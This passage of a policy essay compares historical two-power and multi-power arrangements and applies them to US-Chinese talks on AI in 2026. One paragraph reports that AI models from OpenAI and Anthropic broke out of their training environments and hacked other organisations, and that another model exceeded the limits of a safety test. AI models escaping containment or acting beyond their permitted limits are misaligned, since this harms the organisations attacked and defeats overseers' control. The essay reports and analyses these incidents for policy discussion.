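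But two governments have fewer interests to understand and fewer messages to misread. Oye compares the Cuban missile crisis with the summer of 1914, when it was much harder to work out which governments mattered, what each wanted and what all of them could accept.

Two powers can also create a substitute for a mediator. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where their officials privately discussed complaints about arms control agreements. Jervis reports that one side sometimes stopped or changed an activity that looked like a violation, and sometimes persuaded the other side that it was allowed. The commission dealt with weapons and technical data, which probably made its work easier. It had no authority over the superpowers' rivalry in Angola.

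### Who gains more

Governments may reject a deal that benefits them if it benefits a rival more, because the rival could use the difference against them later. Suppose one power would gain 3 points from a deal and its partner 5. If they are the only great powers, the first falls behind by 2. If there are three other great powers that gain nothing, the first still falls 2 behind its partner but moves 3 ahead of each of the others.

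The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that worries about relative gains generally weaken as the number of states grows. Mosher (2003) disputes two of the assumptions behind this argument. He thinks that governments compare percentage gains, not absolute ones, and that the number of states now rises because existing states break up. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Joseph Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of answering it.

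Snidal's basic point holds at least in simple cases like this one, but it does not mean that every agreement between two powers will fail. The superpowers cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it mainly restrained other countries and so gave neither superpower a clear advantage over the other. Two rivals should find it hardest to agree to limit something that would decide which of them is stronger.

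### When one partner pulls ahead

When one of two partners grows faster, it may demand better terms, as Choi argued, or decide it no longer needs the bargain. The weaker partner has to accept this or resist alone. In a larger group, the other members can combine against the rising power, as four powers did against France in 1840.

Several powers may combine against the wrong one or fail to combine at all. Waltz (2000) adds that a larger number of powers makes it harder to compare their strength and judge whether a coalition will hold. By contrast, two powers can concentrate on assessing each other. Inequality does not always end a partnership, and in Sudan the inequality between Britain and Egypt kept the administration working.

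A partner can also overestimate how much the other needs it. In the 1840s Britain and France had a friendly understanding but competed for influence in Spain. The French leader François Guizot thought acting alone there would cause "at most a temporary coolness", in the words of a historian Jervis quotes. Many British officials were equally confident that the friendship would survive, but it did not. Jervis also cites the historian Donald Kagan's view that Sparta neglected its obligations under its peace treaty with Athens because it thought Athens was committed to the peace whatever Sparta did. Members of a group of any size can make this mistake, but it does more damage when there is no other partner.

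### How many members can an arrangement lose?

An arrangement between two powers ends when either one leaves, while a larger group may survive a departure. But a larger group also has more members who might leave, so its chances of lasting depend on how many members it needs to continue.

Suppose each member independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaving each year. The chance that a particular member is still there after ten years is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

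| Arrangement | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|
| Two members, both necessary | 0.36 |
| Five members, all necessary | 0.08 |
| Five members, can lose one | 0.33 |
| Five members, can lose two | 0.68 |

A group of five that collapses if it loses any member is much more fragile than a pair. If it can survive losing one member, it is still slightly more fragile. It is clearly more stable than a pair only if it can survive losing two.

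The Concert of Europe could often act without some of its members, as it did over Antwerp in 1832, whereas the Allied Control Council for Germany needed all four occupying powers. The Security Council falls between these cases, because a permanent member can veto a decision or let it pass by abstaining.

Members of real arrangements do not leave independently of one another. If they always stayed or left together, each arrangement in the table would have a 0.60 chance of surviving, whatever its size. A general war comes close to this, since it can end cooperation among all the powers at once. A revolution or an election in one country is closer to the independent case.

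### The Anglo-Russian division of Persia, 1907

Britain and Russia competed for influence in Persia, now Iran, throughout the nineteenth century. By 1907 Japan had defeated Russia in war, and leading British officials were more worried about Germany than about Russia. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, Britain's ambassador in St Petersburg, Sir Arthur Nicolson, belonged to an anti-German group in the British government that wanted an alliance with Russia. The Russian foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, argued against the old belief that all of Persia must come under Russian influence.

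On 31 August 1907 Britain and Russia signed a convention that divided Persia into three parts. Russia's sphere was the north, including the capital, Tehran. Britain's was the south-east, near the approaches to British India, and a neutral zone lay between them. Each promised not to seek political or commercial concessions, such as railways and banks, in the other's sphere. In the preamble they promised to respect Persia's independence, but neither had consulted the Persians, who had elected their first parliament the year before.

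The Persians could no longer easily use one power against the other. In 1911 their parliament hired an American, Morgan Shuster, to reform the country's finances. Russia demanded his dismissal and sent troops, and Britain did not try to stop it. The parliament refused to dismiss Shuster, so that December the Persian cabinet closed the parliament and dismissed him.

Britain tolerated this largely because it wanted Russia's support against Germany. By 1914 British officials were complaining that Russia was taking over the administration of the north, but the First World War made the partners need each other more. In 1915 Russia agreed that Britain could add the neutral zone to its sphere. The arrangement ended when the Bolshevik government renounced it after the 1917 revolution.

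The division of Persia between Britain and Russia lasted about ten years. Both feared Germany, a third great power, and that fear helped hold them together. Germany did not mediate between them or protect either from the other.

### The Nazi–Soviet pact, 1939–1941

Germany and the Soviet Union at first kept closely to their bargain of August 1939. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September and the Soviet Union followed on 17 September. When the front lines did not match the division they had secretly agreed on, they revised it, assigning more of central Poland to Germany and most of Lithuania to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union attacked Finland that November and annexed the three Baltic states the next summer. It also sent Germany oil and grain in return for machinery and weapons.

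The fall of France in June 1940 made the Nazi-Soviet pact less useful to Germany, which no longer had to fear a large army in the west. The Soviet Union then took Bessarabia from Romania, as the pact's secret protocol allowed, and northern Bukovina, which the protocol did not mention. In August Germany guaranteed what remained of Romania without consulting Moscow, and in September it began moving troops through Finland, which was in the Soviet sphere.

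Molotov went to Berlin in November to discuss a new division. Hitler encouraged the Soviet Union to expand towards the Indian Ocean, but Molotov kept asking about Finland, Bulgaria and the Turkish Straits. Moscow sent its conditions for a wider pact two weeks later and never received an answer. On 18 December Hitler ordered his generals to prepare to invade the Soviet Union. In January 1941 his government still sold Moscow a disputed strip of Lithuania.

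Stalin ignored repeated warnings of a German attack, and Soviet trains were still delivering goods to Germany when it invaded on 22 June 1941. Britain offered the Soviet Union help the same day. The betrayed partner could therefore get outside help, but that prospect had not deterred Hitler, who expected to win within months.

Germany was free to attack the Soviet Union once France had fallen, which supports the argument that a third strong power can restrain two others. But Hitler had written in the 1920s that Germany should conquer land in Russia, and he would probably have broken an agreement with several powers too if he had thought he could win.

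### Comparing lifespans

The cases told so far can be set side by side by the number of powers that made the decisions:

| Arrangement | Deciding powers | Years it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig and Holstein, 1864–1866 | 2 | Under 2 | War between the partners |
| Nazi–Soviet pact, 1939–1941 | 2 | Under 2 | War between the partners |
| US–Chinese climate leadership, 2014–2016 | 2 | About 2 | An American election |
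| Spheres in Persia, 1907–1917 | 2 | 10 | Revolution in Russia |
| Sudan, 1899–1956 | 2 | 57 | Independence |
| New Hebrides, 1906–1980 | 2 | 74 | Independence |
| Moresnet, 1816–1914 | 2 | 98 | German invasion |
| Samoa, 1889–1899 | 3 | 10 | Partition |
| Cracow, 1815–1846 | 3 | 31 | Annexation by Austria |
| Four-Power Pact, 1933 | 4 | 0 | It never took effect |
| Control council for Germany, 1945–1948 | 4 | Under 3 | Soviet walkout |
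| Allied council for Austria, 1945–1955 | 4 | 10 | Agreed withdrawal |
| Concert of Europe, 1815–1854 (Jervis's dates) | 4, later 5 | 39 | Crimean War |
| Tangier, 1923–1956 | 3, later more | 33, with a gap in 1940–1945 | Return to Morocco |
| UN permanent members, since 1945 | 5 | 81 so far | – |

The median lifespan is 10 years for the pairs and about 20 for the larger groups. But adding one more pair, France and Spain, which have shared the uninhabited Pheasant Island since at least 1856, raises the median for the pairs to more than 30 years, above that of the larger groups.

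The territory the partners shared seems to matter more than the number of partners. The three longest-lived pairs governed, respectively, a zinc mine and its village, a group of remote islands, and a country that one partner dominated. The pairs that lasted less than two years shared land that at least one partner was ready to fight for. Larger groups were also short-lived when the stakes were high, as in Germany after 1945.

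The table also leaves out how many other great powers there were. Waltz and Jervis count the great powers in the world, whereas the table shows the number of partners in each arrangement. Britain and Russia were the only partners in Persia, but there were other great powers, so either could have looked elsewhere for support. Among the older cases, the American–Soviet dealings were the only two-partner arrangement in a world with just two great powers, and they had different results for nuclear proliferation than for regional conflicts.

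Even a cleaner list would be too short. Suppose, as in the illustration above, that 36 per cent of pairs and 68 per cent of larger groups survive for ten years. A researcher would need nearly 40 independent cases of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large a difference by the usual statistical standard. The table has fifteen cases in all, and several are not independent because they share members or ended in the same war.

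A useful comparison of two-power and larger arrangements would match them on stakes, voting rules and outside threats, include proposals that failed before they began, and count war between the partners separately from the end of their cooperation. The closest substitute for such a comparison is a single arrangement whose membership changes while its task stays the same. The coalition of 1918 lost two of its four main powers, and Jervis thinks this made it harder for Britain and France to cooperate, since even together they could not be sure of keeping the peace. But they also disagreed about how harshly to treat Germany, and might have quarrelled over it even if the Americans had stayed.

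## What the record implies for a US–Chinese order for AI

The United States and China set up a formal dialogue on artificial intelligence in September 2026 that includes no other government. They agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to the American side, they have since agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither promise limits the AI systems they can build or applies to other countries, though several proposed agreements would do both.

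### The talks of 2026

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Yang, 2026, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*). In May 2026 Xi discussed rules for AI with Trump in Beijing, but they signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

They went further when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Yang describes the channel as an open line between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent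 and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement about what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had jointly decided to set minimum rules. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes the call for coordination on AI safety to Xi alone and does not mention military AI.

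The account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If an AI system chose a target during a war already under way, the first version would require human involvement, but the second might not. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

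Even the loosely worded Soviet–American agreement of 1973 on preventing nuclear war had a signed text that each side could quote to the other. The American and Chinese presidents will have another chance to put something in writing in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Proposals for limits that would bind others

In September the US and Chinese presidents set rules for other countries on matters other than AI. They agreed that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons and that nobody could be allowed to charge tolls on international waterways, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Proposals for similar rules on AI come mainly from outside government.

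*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals for such an order. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic unless researchers first learn to control it. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, monitor smaller ones and stop research that brings superintelligence closer. The coalition would press other countries to join and would deny advanced chips to those that refused.

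In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely less on a treaty than on states deterring one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give its owner dominance. They also want governments to keep chips and the files of powerful models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They compare this to rival powers' efforts against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

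Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to pace the development of the most advanced models so that safety research could catch up. He also called for tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). García Herrero (2026) writes in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that he wanted to keep the lead of democracies "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering, understandably, since a slowdown on those terms would freeze the race while the United States was ahead. The draft treaty would at least put both countries under the same cap.

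### Five premises

People who expect a US–Chinese order for AI to work often compare it with earlier joint arrangements. The comparison depends on five premises, each supported by some past cases and contradicted by others.

| Premise | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The partners fear something more than they fear each other | Britain and Russia feared Germany when they divided Persia | The victors of 1945 had less to fear from a divided Germany |
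| What they share changes slowly | The borders of 1815 | The balance of power behind the Nazi–Soviet pact, which the fall of France upset |
| Each can see the other defect | Inspectors could count nuclear material | Nobody defined the "unilateral advantage" that the superpowers renounced in 1972 |
| They can reach third parties | Britain and France drove the Dutch out of Antwerp's citadel | Tito ignored the percentages for Yugoslavia |
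| Third parties gain by complying | Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty got the same restraint from their neighbours | The Ottomans thought the Vienna Note endangered their independence |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came closest to meeting all five.

### A fear greater than the rivalry

The dangers of AI became easier to picture in the summer of 2026, and both the United States and China have had a warning. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of a safety test.

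American leaders have mostly talked about a different danger, that China will win the AI race. Two weeks before Xi's visit, Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if it did (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes forceful joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

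The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gives a rough idea of how these two beliefs interact. As before, T is the reward for defecting alone, P is what each side gets when both defect, and mutual cooperation is worth 3. The numbers are again invented.

| What officials believe | T | P | Lowest weight on the future at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Winning the race brings an enormous prize | 20 | 1 | 0.89 |
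| An unrestrained race is a disaster for both | 5 | −20 | 0.08 |
| Both of the above | 20 | −20 | 0.43 |

Cooperation is easy to sustain when officials only fear disaster. When they also believe in an enormous prize, it becomes almost as hard as it would be without either belief. The formula also assumes that a cheated partner can retaliate in the next round. If a lead in AI let the winner keep its advantage for good, the defector would collect T, the payoff from cheating, in every round, and defecting would be the better choice however much the powers cared about the future. Bessent's remark implies something like this permanent advantage. The conclusion changes if the winner might lose control of its own system, because the prize is then worth less.

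The victors of 1815 had an easier problem, because they feared France and could contain it by strengthening its neighbours. The United States and China would have to guard against systems that their own companies are building, so each would be restraining itself. Soviet and American leaders faced a similar problem with their nuclear arsenals. They set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but took another nine years to agree on limits for some of their missiles. The incidents of 2026 were much less frightening than that crisis. For now the premise that both governments would restrain themselves fails, though Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, are probably right that two governments unwilling to slow down still have plenty to discuss.

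### A balance that will not stay still

The AI market changes much faster than the European map of 1815, which was still largely intact in 1853. Yang writes that Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. China also promotes open-source models, which anyone can download. If Washington and Beijing restricted only the models that companies keep on their own servers, people elsewhere could use open-source ones instead. Beijing could slow this by stopping its companies from publishing new models, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

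A cap on computing power would also become less effective over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in roughly two years and seven months, putting it within the draft treaty's cap. This is partly why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training.

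Computing power itself changes more slowly, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. This is the best reason for thinking that a bargain could hold for a while. But the two governments seem to disagree about which of them is gaining. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, while García Herrero points out that China is adding electricity much faster than the United States and seems to be catching up in advanced models. She argues that China would be accepting a ceiling just as its advantages were becoming clearer. A government that expects to be stronger in five years has little reason to make a deal today. Nothing has settled this disagreement the way the Napoleonic Wars did for the powers of 1815.

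### Seeing the other side defect

The superpowers' promises about nuclear weapons lasted longer when they covered things that someone could count. Large data centres, like reactors and missile silos, are hard to hide, but what happens inside them is harder to see. A government could misjudge how much computing power went into a model and accuse a partner that had kept its word.

A more basic problem with the alert channel is that a government cannot report an incident its own companies have not noticed. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only after they had happened. The two sides also have not defined what counts as an incident, so silence could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that somebody chose not to report it.

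It would be harder still to tell whether a person was really involved in a military decision. From outside, an officer who weighs each recommendation looks much the same as one who approves them all within seconds. The agreement Bessent described may still affect how each army trains its officers, but neither side could easily catch the other breaking it.

### Third parties and what they would get

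Few countries have the chips and electricity to train the most advanced models, so an American–Chinese agreement could cover most of this training even if no other country signed. Neither the Concert of Europe nor the nuclear powers had so few outsiders to worry about. But the United States and China would depend on other countries to keep the number of outsiders small. The most advanced chips come mostly from Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines. India and Pakistan exempted only themselves when they refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Netherlands could make an AI agreement harder to enforce everywhere.

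The two powers are also competing for the same third parties. According to García Herrero, China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, centred on open-source models and developing countries. She reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a Chinese model, costs $0.14 for the same amount of text that costs $5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Chinese models handle about two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic from developing countries, according to Yang. In Coe and Vaynman's account of the nuclear treaty, a superpower's threat to withhold help worked only when its rival did not offer a replacement. China is offering a replacement in AI, and it has commercial and diplomatic reasons to continue.

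It is also unclear what other countries would gain from complying. So far Washington and Beijing have publicly promised to warn only each other about incidents, although Hugging Face and other victims of this summer's break-ins have users around the world. A country that gave up cheap Chinese models would want something more valuable in return.

García Herrero, an economist who writes on Europe and China, calls the position of everyone except the two leaders the "N-2 problem". She expects the United States and China to handle their own incidents bilaterally while each leads a separate club of countries. She thinks Europe will be left regulating products it does not make. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed slower development on 16 September, and eight EU member states supported a call at the United Nations to control the most advanced models, but neither had any visible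 effect on the summit. Like India in 1967, these governments wanted the two leading powers to do more for their safety.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said in Davos in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies so as not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (giant computing companies). *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition of middle powers use trade and other pressure to restrain the superpowers. Smaller states have had some success against a great-power agreement before. Poland and the Little Entente got the Four-Power Pact of 1933 rewritten, but they had treaties with France, one of the four, and could not rely on each other. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have leverage over the supply of chips, but they would have to act together,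 and all depend on American protection.

### Missile or pathogen

Yang thinks the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the usual model for a US–Chinese incident channel, suits only a small part of the problem. Nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, which keep them in known places under a chain of command. AI models spread through companies and individual users in many countries, so he would treat the risk more like a disease and build an early-warning system.

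The better comparison depends on the danger. Only governments with advanced arsenals can let an AI system launch missiles, and two of them can usefully discuss that risk alone. But if thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, the first government to notice trouble might be Brazil's or Kenya's, and neither has a direct channel to Bessent or He.

Cooperation against disease has also been slow. Twelve states met in Paris in 1851 to coordinate defences against cholera, but governments did not agree on their first effective convention until 1892, partly because they disagreed about how the disease spread. Experts disagree about AI risk at least as much. Governments also have reasons not to report problems. A government that announces an outbreak may lose trade and visitors, and China hid the extent of the SARS outbreak in early 2003. A government that reported a runaway model would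 show its main rival a weakness in one of its leading companies.

Unlike a virus, which copies itself using whatever host it finds, the largest AI models need expensive chips to run. Governments that control the supply of chips therefore have some influence even over models that have already spread.

### Is the past too gloomy or too encouraging?

The historical cases probably make a US–Chinese order for AI look harder than it is. Most of them involved land, which one power could gain only if another went without. The United States and China, however, would both benefit if neither lost control of its AI systems. Many outsiders also seem to want limits on AI, whereas the Dutch in 1831 and the Ottomans in 1853 resisted terms that would have reduced their territory or authority.

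But past arrangements had advantages that this one would lack. Diplomats in 1815 had decades to adjust to shifts in power, while AI can change the balance between one meeting and the next. They also bargained over things their governments controlled, whereas private companies develop the most advanced American models, and those companies disagree with one another. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resisted it.

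Washington nevertheless has some control over American companies. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced chip it lets Nvidia sell to China is the second-tier H200, and only under licence. The German Marshall Fund says the administration has also set up a strict, though nominally voluntary, review of new models before their release. Trump could use such powers to make American companies comply with a bargain with Xi, but he has rejected calls to slow them down.
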